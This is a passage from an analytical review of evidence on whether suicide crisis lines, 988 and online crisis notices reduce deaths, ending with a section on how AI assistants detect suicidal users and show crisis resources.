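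The 88% who said the call stopped them can't all be counted as lives saved. In the same interviews, 111 people said they had been "not at all likely" to act on their thoughts when they called. Even if everyone who gave a different answer about the call's effect was in that group, at least 57 of the 111 must have said that the call stopped them. The 2016 paper put the Lifeline's callers at about a million a year, a quarter of them suicidal. If 88% of those suicidal callers would otherwise have died, the line was preventing about 220,000 suicides a year, an implausible figure more than four times the number that now occur in the United States. Callers probably meant that the call got them through a bad moment, which is valuable but much harder to convert into deaths prevented.

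Refusals and missed interviews can't fully account for the favourable answers. After adjusting for people the researchers left out at random, about 54% of those whom counsellors approached took part. Even if the call had helped none of the others, it would have helped 53% of everyone approached. Leaving out the people whom counsellors never approached is a more serious problem. Counsellors asked for permission only at the end of the call, so the study missed anyone who hung up early, and they did not ask callers who needed emergency services. The study therefore excluded many of the people most likely to have had a bad experience.

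Users of other services, whose results Gould and colleagues summarise, were also mostly positive:

| Service | How people answered | Said it helped | Effect on suicidal people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeline calls | Interview, about two weeks later | 98% | 88% said it stopped them from killing themselves |
| Veterans Crisis Line | Interview | 82% | 83% said it helped stop them |
| Crisis Text Line | Automated survey | Nearly 90% | Nearly half were less suicidal by the end |
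| Lifeline chat | Automated survey | 67% | Nearly half were less suicidal by the end |

This doesn't show that phone calls work better than chats, because people may be more polite to an interviewer than to an automated form, and the Crisis Text Line figure for helpfulness includes people who weren't suicidal. Chat results have also been less impressive when researchers judged the conversations. Mokkenstorm and colleagues read 526 logs from a Dutch crisis chat and found that 20% of users seemed to feel better by the end, while 33% did not.

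### Why feeling better after a call is weak evidence

A suicidal crisis often eases by itself. As with the Tumblr courses, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the call from improvement that would have happened anyway.

The size of the improvement also depends on who measures it and how. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) describes an Australian study in which raters listened to 100 taped calls to a children's helpline. They found a clear fall in suicidal thoughts, with 14% of callers still suicidal at the end. It also describes a study of 1,206 calls to suicide prevention centres in Quebec, where silent monitors rated how close each caller was to acting. By that measure, 16% of callers improved, 8% got worse and 76% didn't change.

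Longer follow-up brings another problem, because the people in most danger may be the hardest to reach. The Quebec researchers had follow-up data for only 8.7% of their original sample. A Chinese hotline reached 1,656 of its 2,000 high-risk callers aged 12 to 25, but the 344 it could not reach were more likely to have had high suicidal intent at the start of the call, according to *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers*. Of those it reached, 16.8% attempted suicide or otherwise acted on suicidal thoughts within a year. The study had no comparison group, so that figure can't show whether the hotline helped.

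Comparing callers with the general public has the opposite bias, because lonely and mentally ill people are more likely to use a helpline. In Hong Kong, older people who used a telephone helpline died by suicide at about 2.6 times the rate of others their age. The study measured deaths reliably and was the only one that Hoffberg and colleagues rated as having a low risk of bias. Even so, the higher rate is not evidence that the helpline failed to help them.

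Hoffberg and colleagues reviewed 33 studies published up to 2018, rated 80% of them at high risk of bias, and concluded that high-quality evidence of effectiveness was lacking. The more recent *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts* found that all nine studies of telephone lines in its sample reported less suicidal distress after the call. But natural recovery would produce the same pattern in every before-and-after study, so the agreement among the nine is less reassuring than it seems.

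### Studies with a better comparison

A crisis line cannot ethically test whether it helps by leaving a random half of its calls unanswered, because some callers might be about to die. Researchers can, however, randomise the kind of help people get, or offer an extra service to a random half of a group who are all receiving ordinary care.

#### Training counsellors at random

*Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training on the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Cross and colleagues, 2013) took the first approach. Lifeline centres received the training, known as ASIST, in a randomised order, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Silent monitors rated 1,507 calls from suicidal people to 17 centres.

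Callers were more likely to seem less suicidal by the end of the call if the counsellor had taken the course (odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 2.18). For example, if half of callers improved with an untrained counsellor, about 64% would improve with a trained one. Callers who spoke to trained counsellors also seemed less depressed, less overwhelmed and more hopeful. Because the order of training was random, natural recovery can't easily explain these differences.

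This is the best evidence that a crisis call can help a suicidal person. But it compares calls taken by trained and untrained counsellors, so in principle the untrained ones could have made callers worse while the trained ones had no effect. The outcome was also a monitor's impression at the end of the call. It isn't clear which part of the training worked. Trained counsellors talked more about reasons for living and mixed feelings about dying, but SPRC's *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* notes that they were no more likely to show empathy or to ask about past attempts and current plans.

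#### Giving half of the patients a hotline

For *The impact of a telephone hotline on suicide attempts and self-injurious behaviors*, Buronfosse, Robin and colleagues (2024) recruited 315 French patients with borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable emotions and often repeated self-harm. All of them continued their usual treatment, and a randomly chosen half also received the number of a 24-hour hotline staffed by psychologists specially trained in the disorder.

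Over the next year, patients with the hotline averaged 0.41 suicide attempts each (40 in total), compared with 1.18 (100 in total) for the others. But the share of patients who made at least one attempt was almost the same, at 28.9% (28 patients) with the hotline and 30.6% (26 patients) without it. The hotline may have helped people avoid a second or third attempt, but there is no sign that it prevented first attempts during the year.

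A few patients with many attempts could account for much of the gap. The researchers also lost contact with 42% of the patients and left them out of the analysis, so the result is promising but uncertain. It may not apply to someone who calls 988 once after seeing a notice, because these patients could call the same small team of specialists for a year. One person in each group died by suicide.

#### Using the accidents of who gets through

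Crisis Text Line assigns people to counsellors at random, as *Adapting from Downturns* (2026) explains. If people assigned to one counsellor consistently end up calmer than people assigned to another, the counsellor is probably the reason. With records of more than 1.5 million conversations, researchers could detect even small differences. But this comparison would show only that some counsellors are better than others, not how people would have done without a counsellor.

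Missed calls allow something closer to that comparison. If two similar people call within minutes of each other and only one gets through, the other person's outcome shows roughly what happens without a conversation. *Crisis Helplines* describes Danish researchers who have a telephone company's records of missed calls and planned to link data on callers to suicide attempts and deaths over the following three months. Comparing everyone who got through with everyone who didn't would be misleading, though. Another Danish study, *Use of suicide prevention helpline services by first-time, frequent, and daily callers* (2025), found that a small group of daily callers made most of the calls and were more likely to get an answer.

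*The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* (Hansen, Kannan and Zhang, 2026) compared US states that had been leaving many calls unanswered locally with states that had not. After 988 launched, answer rates improved more in the first group, but the study detected no extra fall in suicide deaths there. Because it covers whole populations, and most people never call, the study tests premise 5 more than whether a call helps the caller.

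### Waiting times and unanswered contacts

A crisis line can't help someone who gives up before a counsellor answers. The US Government Accountability Office, or GAO, which audits federal programmes, published figures for July 2022 to September 2025 in *Capacity and Federal Assessment of the 988 Lifeline* (2026):

| | Calls | Texts | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts in September 2025 | 460,264 | 119,747 | 92,936 |
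| Share answered | Rose from about 83% to 90% | Between 82% and 100% | Between 70% and 99% |
| Average wait, by month | 31 to 39 seconds | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |

The answer rate rose even though call volume nearly doubled over this period. Texts and chats are less reliable, and their long waits came partly from sudden surges in demand. This matters for notices because many now invite people to text or chat.

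The averages also understate how long people wait. Timing starts only after the person has chosen from the menu, according to SAMHSA's *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics*. The state reports count only contacts that a counsellor answered, so someone who waits five minutes and hangs up doesn't raise the average.

According to 988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report July 2026* (2026), the network sent about 500,000 calls that month to centres in the caller's state or territory. Those centres answered 86% and passed about 5% to national backup centres. The remaining 9%, about 47,000 calls, ended before anyone answered. Some of those callers will have changed their minds or lost their connection, and some will have called back. Rhode Island's centres answered 99% of calls, Florida's 73% and Texas's 68%. In Texas, 5,840 callers hung up or were cut off that month.

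Backup centres reduce the harm from local staff shortages. An unanswered call moves to one after about two minutes, and a text or chat after about five. The counsellor there may know little about local services but can still talk to the person. State officials told the GAO that low pay, stressful work and night shifts make it hard to keep staff. A notice that prompted many more calls would add to the strain on staff, and if counsellors were all busy, some of the added contacts could displace other callers.

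### Uneven quality

The quality of help also depends on who answers. The worst published findings come from 2003 and 2004, when Mishara and colleagues listened silently to 1,431 calls to an American network that preceded the Lifeline. Helpers didn't ask about suicidal thoughts in half of the calls and fell below minimum standards in 15.6%. In four calls, the helper told the caller to go ahead and kill themselves.

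Those findings are more than 20 years old, and they led to changes. In the early monitoring, helpers sent emergency services in only 6 of 33 cases where a suicide attempt was under way. By 2012, counsellors in the Lifeline network sent them in about 77% of such cases. In California in 2014, Ramchand and colleagues found that counsellors at Lifeline centres asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at hotlines outside the network. Under the present policy, counsellors must ask every time, but there seems to be no recent national figure for how often they do.

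Helpers' experience appears to matter more than whether they are paid. In the Quebec study, volunteers and paid staff did about equally well, but callers became more suicidal during 12.2% of calls with less experienced helpers, compared with 5.4% of calls with helpers who had more than 140 hours' practice. High staff turnover could therefore lower quality even at a centre that answers every call.

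### Police and emergency services

In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, 41% worried that contacting 988 would lead to a police visit, and 40% worried that they would be forced to go to hospital. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) cites the poll and gives the fullest figures on how often emergency services are involved. Drapeau works for Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs the 988 network.

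Of 1,968,317 calls between late 2019 and 2023, counsellors sent emergency services in 2.0%. They did so without the caller's consent in 0.8%, or up to 1.1% counting every case where responders could not find the person. But among callers whom counsellors judged to be in imminent danger, they sent emergency services without consent in 24.8% of cases. The reassurance that this happens in about 1% of calls is therefore misleading for someone about to attempt suicide, although it is accurate for callers overall.

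Even these figures are uncertain. Centres chose whether to report, and by the end of the period only 20 were still doing so. Practice also varies widely. At four centres in 2007, the share of calls that led to an emergency dispatch, with or without consent, ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* notes that the data don't show how many dispatches involved police rather than paramedics. In early 2024, the American policy organisation CLASP (2024) said that nobody had released data on how many people were hospitalised against their will after contacting the line.

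Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) argues that crisis lines should stop all interventions without consent. In a statement on police involvement, 988 Lifeline (2024) concedes that a police response has "questionable efficacy" for preventing suicide, but defends acting when someone's life is in immediate danger and they can't or won't agree to help. One reason it has given is that most suicidal people remain undecided about dying. This is consistent with the 2025 interviews, in which only 16.9% of callers said they had definitely wanted to die when they called.

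The case for sending an ambulance is strong when a caller has already made an attempt during the call. The decision is harder when the counsellor only fears an attempt. A visit might save that caller but also discourage them, or others who hear about it, from calling in future. No study seems to weigh these effects against each other, and the interviews in which 98% of callers said they had been helped excluded calls that needed emergency services.

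### People the lines may serve less well

Callers who were already seeing a mental health professional were more likely than other callers to have suicidal thoughts again after the call (50.3% compared with 32.6%). They were about as likely as other callers to say that the call had helped, so they may have had longer-lasting problems. Similarly, people who texted Crisis Text Line with severe depression, anxiety or isolation reported worse results than other texters. A single conversation may help more with a short-term crisis than with a long-term illness.

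Among Asian American callers, 9 of 21 (42.9%) said the call had helped a lot, compared with about 70% or more of other groups. The sample was small and these callers were interviewed during the pandemic, so the difference is worth studying further but is not established.

The national backup centres work only in English, so a Spanish speaker whose call goes unanswered has to stay in the queue. The 2025 interviews did not cover the Spanish-language service, so their results may not apply to its callers.

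In July 2025, the network also closed a service for LGBTQ+ young people, a high-risk group. The service had let them choose counsellors with specialised training since September 2022, and it received 69,571 contacts in June 2025. Congress has since restored the funding, but in March 2026 SAMHSA officials told the GAO that they were still working through the requirements.

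## Whether deaths have fallen

Premise 5 is that notices lead to enough helpful contacts to lower the number of suicides. No published study appears to have tested this. Cheng and Yom-Tov measured later searches, and Onie and colleagues counted clicks and calls, but neither study tracked deaths. The nearest evidence comes from signs at places where suicides recur, a hit song, the launch of 988 and the early growth of the Samaritans in Britain. Someone has reported fewer deaths than expected in each case, but for 988 and the Samaritans, a more careful comparison found no such fall.

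National statistics alone can't show whether the notices prevent deaths. Between 2010, when Google's box went live in the United States, and 2022, the suicide rate among Americans aged 15 to 34 rose from about 11 to nearly 18 per 100,000, according to Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026). This doesn't show that the box caused harm, because a great deal else changed in those years and the rate might have risen faster without it. For the same reason, anyone who credits a notice with a fall in deaths needs an estimate of how many people would have died without it.

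### Signs and phones where suicides recur

A sign with a helpline number at a place where several people have died by suicide is the closest physical equivalent of a notice. Both are short and appear whether or not anyone asks for them, and some of the people who read them are in immediate danger.

*Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* (Pirkis and colleagues, 2015) pooled studies of places where suicides are frequent. Suicides per year fell by about half after sites introduced measures that encourage people to seek help, such as signs and crisis phones (rate ratio 0.49, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.83). Barriers and other physical restrictions cut deaths by about 91%. Many sites introduce several measures at once, but deaths also fell by about 61% where help-seeking measures were introduced alone (ratio 0.39, interval 0.19 to 0.80), so barriers can't account for the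 whole benefit.

These numbers come from very few studies. An earlier review with the same title, by Cox and colleagues (2013), found only three on signs and phones. All three recorded fewer suicides afterwards, but at an American site police patrols began at the same time as the phones, and in Hong Kong the hotline numbers were part of a wider community programme. The third study, by King and Frost, evaluated signs giving the Samaritans' contact details at sites in one part of England. Deaths fell at those sites and did not change at nearby sites without signs.

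Comparing a site with others nearby accounts for anything that affected the whole area, but not for how sites are chosen for signs. Authorities tend to put up signs after a run of deaths. Suppose a site averages five deaths a year, has ten in one bad year and then gets a sign. If deaths returned to five, the sign would appear to have halved them even if nobody read it, while deaths at nearby sites that never had a bad year would stay level. People might also go somewhere else, so that deaths fell at the site but not across the area.

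Pirkis and colleagues also removed one outlier before pooling the results. It appears to be Stack's *Crisis Phones* (2015), which re-examined the American site in Cox and colleagues' review using many more years of data. Six phones with signs were installed there in July 1999. Over the next decade, 27 suicidal people used them, and the phones were credited with preventing 26 deaths. Yet 106 people died at the site in the 13 years after installation, up from 48 in the 13 years before.

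Stack suggests that imitation, encouraged partly by a blog about the site, drove the rise in deaths. If so, the phones may have saved lives even as imitation brought more people there. The 26 rescues don't show whether they did, because nobody knows how many of the 27 callers would otherwise have died. There may have been good statistical reasons to drop the study, but the pooled estimate then leaves out the one clear case in which deaths rose.

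This is the most encouraging of the four bodies of evidence for notices, because it suggests that a few words and a phone number can matter at the right moment. But the halving of deaths won't carry over to search engines. Most people who see a notice on a results page are probably not in danger, while those who see a sign at a suicide site are much more likely to be. A crisis phone at the site also connects the person immediately.

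### A song named after the hotline number

In April 2017 the American rapper Logic released "1-800-273-8255", a song whose title was then the Lifeline's number. In the song, a caller who wants to die talks to a counsellor and decides to live. Logic performed it at the MTV Video Music Awards that August, to 5.4 million viewers, and at the Grammy Awards the following January.

Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Logic's hip hop song*, used tweets about the song to find the days when it had the most attention. To forecast the calls and suicides expected without the song, they fitted a model to daily figures from January 2010 to early April 2017. The model accounted for the trend, the seasonal pattern and the way one day's count carries over to the next. They then estimated how far calls and suicides on the high-attention days differed from the forecast, allowing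 for celebrity suicides, National Suicide Prevention Week and a controversial television drama about suicide.

| Event | Days | Change in calls (95% interval) | Change in suicides (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song released | 3 | +618 (+62 to +1,173) | −33 (−77 to +11) |
| MTV awards | 28 | +10,215 (+6,112 to +14,318) | −150 (−364 to +63) |
| Grammy Awards | 3 | +759 (+200 to +1,317) | −30 (−75 to +14) |
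| These three combined | 34 | +9,915 (+6,594 to +13,236) | −245 (−453 to −36) |
| Video released | 5 | +301 (−586 to +1,188) | +37 (−24 to +98) |
| News reports of extra calls | 3 | +476 (−83 to +1,036) | +35 (−9 to +80) |

(The combined row isn't the sum of the three above it, because that model assumes the same daily effect on all 34 days.)

The 6.9% rise in calls is convincing because it was largest when attention to the song was greatest and held up in every version of the analysis. The evidence for the 5.5% fall in suicides is much weaker. None of the three events showed a clear fall by itself, and the combined fall was no longer statistically significant when the researchers added the two smaller events, which covered eight more days. The three-event result deserves more weight because the researchers had planned that analysis in advance and ran the other as an extra check, but it is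 still fragile. Three of the twelve authors worked for Vibrant, which runs the Lifeline, though none of them was among those with full access to the data.

The two results are also hard to reconcile, because 9,915 extra calls and 245 fewer deaths work out to one fewer death for every 40 calls. In the United States, about one person dies by suicide each year for every 340 who seriously consider it. Even if every extra call came from a different suicidal person and removed all danger for a year, the calls would have prevented only about 29 deaths. Callers may be in several times more danger than the average person with suicidal thoughts, but many aren't suicidal at all, so the calls probably can't explain most of the estimated fall.

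Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues suggest that the song might have helped in other ways. It might have prompted people to turn to family or friends, or the story itself might have helped. Hearing how someone got through a suicidal crisis seems to protect people in a similar position, which researchers call the Papageno effect. In an editorial published with the study, Alexandra Pitman of University College London counted it as further support for this effect but said that it would take more work to understand how the song might have helped, as Medical Xpress (2021) reported. If the story was what helped, the study provides little evidence about notices that give a phone number without a story.

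More calls to the Lifeline do not necessarily mean fewer deaths. Earlier peaks in calls almost always followed harmful events, such as celebrity suicides, and suicides often rose at the same time. The study's model included two widely reported celebrity deaths. Calls clearly rose after them, and the increase in suicides came close to statistical significance. If more people call from a company's notice after such a death, the increase could reflect greater distress.

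### Suicide deaths after the launch of 988

A study by Vishal Patel and two colleagues, published in *JAMA* in April 2026, linked the launch of the 988 hotline to an 11% drop in youth suicide deaths (AJMC, *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths*, 2026). The switch to 988 in July 2022 came with about $1.5 billion to expand the crisis centres. The closure of 988's service for LGBTQ+ young people three years later made Patel wonder whether the hotline had been performing badly.

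The team used the same kind of model as the song study used, fitted to deaths from 1999 until the launch. The model forecast 39,901 suicides among people aged 15 to 34 between July 2022 and December 2024. The actual number was 35,529, or 4,372 fewer than forecast (95% confidence interval 3,395 to 5,349).

| Group | Growth in answered calls | Suicides compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 15 to 34, whole country | not given | −11.0% |
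| Ages 15 to 34, ten states with most growth in calls | +146.2% | −18.2% |
| Ages 15 to 34, ten states with least growth | +23.6% | −10.6% |
| Ages 65 and over, whole country | not given | −4.5% |

A fall this large is very unlikely to be random variation around the old trend, but the confidence interval doesn't account for the possibility that the trend was about to turn anyway. Jonathan Singer, a professor of social work, pointed to the end of the pandemic as one possible reason for such a turn in a New York Times report, which the Miami Herald also published as *Youth Suicides Declined After Creation of National Hotline*. Suicide prevention programmes were also starting in schools and faith communities at about the same time.

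Patel's team reran the forecast without the pandemic years, and deaths were still lower than expected, so unusually high pandemic deaths hadn't inflated the forecast. But the rerun can't show how young people's mental health would have changed anyway as ordinary life resumed. Cancer deaths didn't change, which argues against a general fall in deaths at these ages, but nobody would expect loneliness or reopened schools to affect cancer deaths. Young people in England, where the national crisis line hadn't changed, saw no similar fall in suicides. That makes an international trend less likely, but the cause could still be any change specific to the United States.

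The result for older people suggests that the estimate for young adults may be too high. Older people use 988 less, yet their suicides were 4.5% below forecast. If whatever caused that also affected the young, about 6.5 of the 11 points would remain, or some 2,600 deaths. The choice of age group may also have inflated the estimate. According to Harvard Gazette, the effect looked slight when the team first examined all ages together, and the large fall appeared once they split the data. A group chosen after a first look at the data tends to show a bigger change than one named in advance, although young adults were a sensible choice because they use 988 the most.

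#### What the differences between states show

Patel and colleagues treat the larger fall in deaths in states where 988 calls grew fastest as a sign that 988 was responsible. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, objects that growth in calls is unlikely to be random. Those states may also have been investing more in other kinds of prevention.

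Growth in calls was about six times as large in the first group of states as in the second, but the fall in deaths was less than twice as large. A straight line through the two groups implies a fall of about 9% in a state where calls didn't grow. Two points are a crude basis for a line, and the forecast may have been wrong by different amounts in different states. Even so, most of the 11% fall seems to have had little to do with the growth in calls.

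The state comparison by Hansen and colleagues is a better test. It detected no extra fall in deaths where local answering improved most. They grouped states by their unanswered calls before the launch, which 988 could not have influenced, and comparing states removes the effect of anything that changed equally across the country, such as the end of the pandemic. Their estimates were also precise enough to rule out even modest short-run reductions, which is evidence that the extra local capacity had little or no effect on deaths over that period.

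The study tests a different thing from Patel and colleagues, so it doesn't contradict them outright. The shorter number and the national publicity reached every state, so a comparison between states would miss any lives they saved. Before 2022, many of the calls that a state failed to answer went to a backup centre elsewhere, so those callers may still have reached a counsellor, though not a local one. The study does undermine the idea that the $1.5 billion saved lives by getting more calls answered locally.

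#### Other explanations for the fall

Other crisis services grew over the same period by one measure but declined slightly by another. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) cites a survey of state agencies in which the volume of work rose by 40% from 2022 for mobile crisis teams and more than doubled at crisis stabilisation centres. A study led by the research organisation RAND, described in Healthcare Innovation's *Study*, measured which services treatment facilities offered and found small declines in mobile crisis response and suicide prevention after 988's launch. Both findings could be true if fewer facilities were each doing more.

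KFF also reports that deaths by the most common method have risen every year since 2019, while deaths by all other methods combined have fallen every year since 2022. It is not obvious why a hotline would produce that pattern, so at least one of the two trends probably has another cause.

The size of the estimate is less of a problem here than in the song study. 988 received about 16.3 million contacts from its launch to the end of 2024, according to Axios' *Where the 988 mental health hotline is used most — and least* (2025). The old line was receiving about 277,000 a month just before the switch, and at that rate would have received about 8.3 million over the same period. The difference is roughly 8 million extra contacts, or one fewer death for about every 1,800, compared with one for every 40 in the song study. These ratios are too far apart for both to be the effect of a call to the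 same hotline.

In the New York Times report, Patel said that among young people "suicide mortality is lower than it would have been without the program". This is a stronger claim than the paper makes, since the paper says its design rules out firm causal conclusions. Nationally, suicides at all ages declined only modestly in 2024, less than the headline figure might suggest.

Following individual callers would avoid some of this guesswork, but the call centres lack meaningful data on what happens to people afterwards, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026). More data exist for the Veterans Crisis Line, where researchers examined suicides and attempts following 158,927 calls made between 2010 and 2015, according to The Journalist's Resource. Suicide rates were particularly high in the first month after a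 veteran's first call, then declined over the year but stayed above the rate for other patients in the veterans' health system. The study wasn't designed to test whether the calls helped, and we would expect this pattern either way because people call when they are in danger.

### The dispute over the Samaritans

The argument over whether crisis lines lower suicide rates is much older than 988. The Samaritans began in Britain in 1953 to help "the suicidal and despairing". By about 1969 they had more than 120 branches and over 50,000 clients a year, according to *A Comparison Between 'Samaritan Suicides' and Living Samaritan Clients*, which used suicide prevention as the test of their effectiveness. Britain's suicide rate had been falling since 1963 while the number of branches grew, and the Samaritans believed the two were connected.

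Household gas also became less poisonous over those years, and everyone had access to medical and psychiatric care. Defenders of the Samaritans replied that suicide had increased in other countries with similar conditions. Neither side could prove its case with national figures, because Samaritans branches, the gas supply and medical care were all changing at the same time.

Comparing towns was a better approach. In 1968 Christopher Bagley compared 15 towns with a Samaritans branch to matched towns without one, and found a significant reduction in suicide in the towns with a branch. If the gas supply changed in much the same way in both sets of towns, it couldn't explain the difference. But the conclusion depends on how well the towns were matched, because towns where volunteers start a branch may differ from others in wealth, age or community life, any of which could affect the suicide rate.

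Jennings, Barraclough and Moss repeated the comparison in *Have the Samaritans lowered the suicide rate?* (1978), choosing control towns in four ways that they considered better than Bagley's. None produced a statistically significant difference. They concluded that this "seriously weakened" the scientific case that the Samaritans had reduced suicide.

They could have missed a small effect from the Samaritans because a single town has few suicides. In a town with ten suicides a year, a 10% reduction is one fewer death, which ordinary yearly variation would hide. A 1997 review by David Lester, summarised in Lifeline Australia's *Research & Evaluation of Crisis Lines* (2013), identified fourteen studies of whether places with crisis centres had lower suicide rates. Their results were slightly positive or neutral, and Lester's own earlier work had found a "consistent though weak" association.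 Crisis centres may have slightly reduced suicide, or they may have tended to open in places where it was already becoming less common.

All of these studies concern the effect of having an entire service, but notices can supply only some of its callers. If a crisis line lowered a town's suicide rate by 2%, and a tenth of its callers came from notices and benefited as much as the rest, the notices would lower the rate by 0.2%. In a town with ten suicides a year, that is one fewer death every 50 years.

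### Separating a notice from the campaign around it

Google's box had already been running for seven years when Logic's song came out and for twelve when 988 launched, so neither study measured its effect. The lack of a fall in deaths in England is not evidence against notices, because users there had also been seeing the box for years before the comparison began.

In July 2022 the US suicide-crisis line got a shorter number, 988, and Google's notice began displaying it. Crisis centres were also better funded, and there was a burst of publicity. Even if Patel and colleagues are right that these changes saved thousands of lives, their result reflects the combined effect. The notice could have contributed anything from none of that effect to a substantial part of it.

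Sometimes the credit for a call can't be divided, even in principle. Google searches for the Lifeline rose by nearly 10% in the four weeks after the song's release. A teenager might hear the song, search for the hotline and tap the number in the box. Google could count that call as a success for its notice, and Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues would count it among the 9,915 they attributed to the song, so adding the two totals would count it twice. The teenager wouldn't have searched without the song, but without the box might have tapped the first ordinary result or dialled the number in the song's title.

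An effect from notices could also be worthwhile but too small to detect in these figures. Under the invented rates used earlier, notices would prevent about 49 deaths a year, or about 120 at all ages over the 30 months of the 988 study. That study's estimate is uncertain by nearly 1,000 deaths in either direction for people aged 15 to 34 alone. Measuring the notices' effect would require varying them while keeping the rest of the campaign the same.

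## What AI assistants do when a user mentions suicide

When a user plainly states suicidal thoughts, current AI assistants almost always recommend outside help. They differ much more in how specific the recommendation is, whether a crisis banner appears beside it, and what happens if the user rejects it. Most of the evidence comes from scripted conversations, because the companies have published little about real ones.

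### How the systems respond

Part of the response is the assistant's own reply. Companies train their models to answer suicidal statements with concern and to recommend contacting a crisis line or another person. Because the model writes a new reply each time, the recommendation can vary between conversations.

A banner or card usually depends on separate software. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, describe how this works in Ash, a mental health app made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work. A fast model flags any message that might concern suicide or self-harm, which produces many false alarms. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages, and if it confirms a suicide risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources. This software doesn't take Ash's own messages as input, so the banner can appear beside an ordinary reply.

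OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its classifiers sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was. Claude's banner also depends on a classifier, and Gemini has a "one-touch" card.

A company can also have a different model answer than the one the user chose. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI said in September 2025 that it was starting to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to slower "reasoning" models. The company said these models applied its safety guidelines more consistently.

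Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also been able to use warning signs from one conversation in later ones. If a user describes a suicide plan on Monday and asks a question on Tuesday, the second conversation may look safe by itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests of risk spread over several conversations, the notes increased safe responses about suicide and self-harm by 39%. OpenAI didn't give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%.

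#### Alerts to people the user knows

ChatGPT can alert a parent if a teenager's linked account shows signs of acute distress, and Meta has a similar alert for its own assistant. In May 2026, OpenAI began offering adults an optional feature called Trusted Contact. The user names another adult in ChatGPT's settings, and that person has a week to accept. If software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and decide whether to send an alert. The contact learns that self-harm came up but doesn't see any of the chat.

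Trusted Contact might help someone who would never call a stranger. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who ran focus groups with people who had been suicidal, told NPR that they wanted to be able to choose a contact while thinking clearly. But the feature doesn't help someone who hasn't set it up before a crisis, and many users may not know it exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of it. When she asked ChatGPT's voice assistant, which doesn't yet support the feature, it suggested that she was thinking of a different app. OpenAI told NPR that there had been "good adoption" but gave no figures.

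Even if many users sign up, the people who most need the feature might not. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. Someone who believes this may be reluctant to name a friend.

#### OpenAI's own test results

OpenAI appears to have published more results than its competitors, but most of these results measure whether ChatGPT follows OpenAI's own policy. In October 2025, OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Automated graders found that 91% of the replies complied with the policy, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians judged that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than the older GPT-4o.

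The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health topics they rated. They probably disagreed in part about what makes a good reply, so any single score is hard to interpret.

### How many users mention suicide

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI doesn't appear to have updated either figure, but ChatGPT had grown to more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If 0.15% of users still have such conversations, that is about 1.35 million people a week.

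Classifier errors could easily distort this estimate because the conversations are so rare. Wrongly flagging one user in every 1,000 would account for two-thirds of the 0.15%, while the estimate would be too low if the classifier missed half of the real cases. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures a great deal.

Estimates from different organisations are also hard to compare. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, suggest that published figures on emotional uses of chatbots diverge partly because studies define those uses differently. OpenAI's 0.15% covers signs of planning or intent, so it leaves out people who mention only a passing wish to be dead. It is also a weekly figure, so the number of people having such a conversation at least once a year could be several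 times higher.

### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The law, Senate Bill 243, also requires operators to publish their procedures for these conversations. As passed in 2025, it requires them to send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report, starting in July 2027, that includes the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. New York has required AI companions to detect suicidal statements and refer users to crisis services since November 2025, but its law does not require operators to report the number of referrals.

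Both laws were written mainly for companion products. California defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, so companies could dispute whether a general assistant qualifies as one.

The California reports should give the public its first regular counts of chatbot referrals. These counts will cover only what the chatbot displayed or wrote, so they won't show how many people contacted a service. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* that the laws also don't specify what should happen when a user turns the referral down.

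### Whether the banner appears

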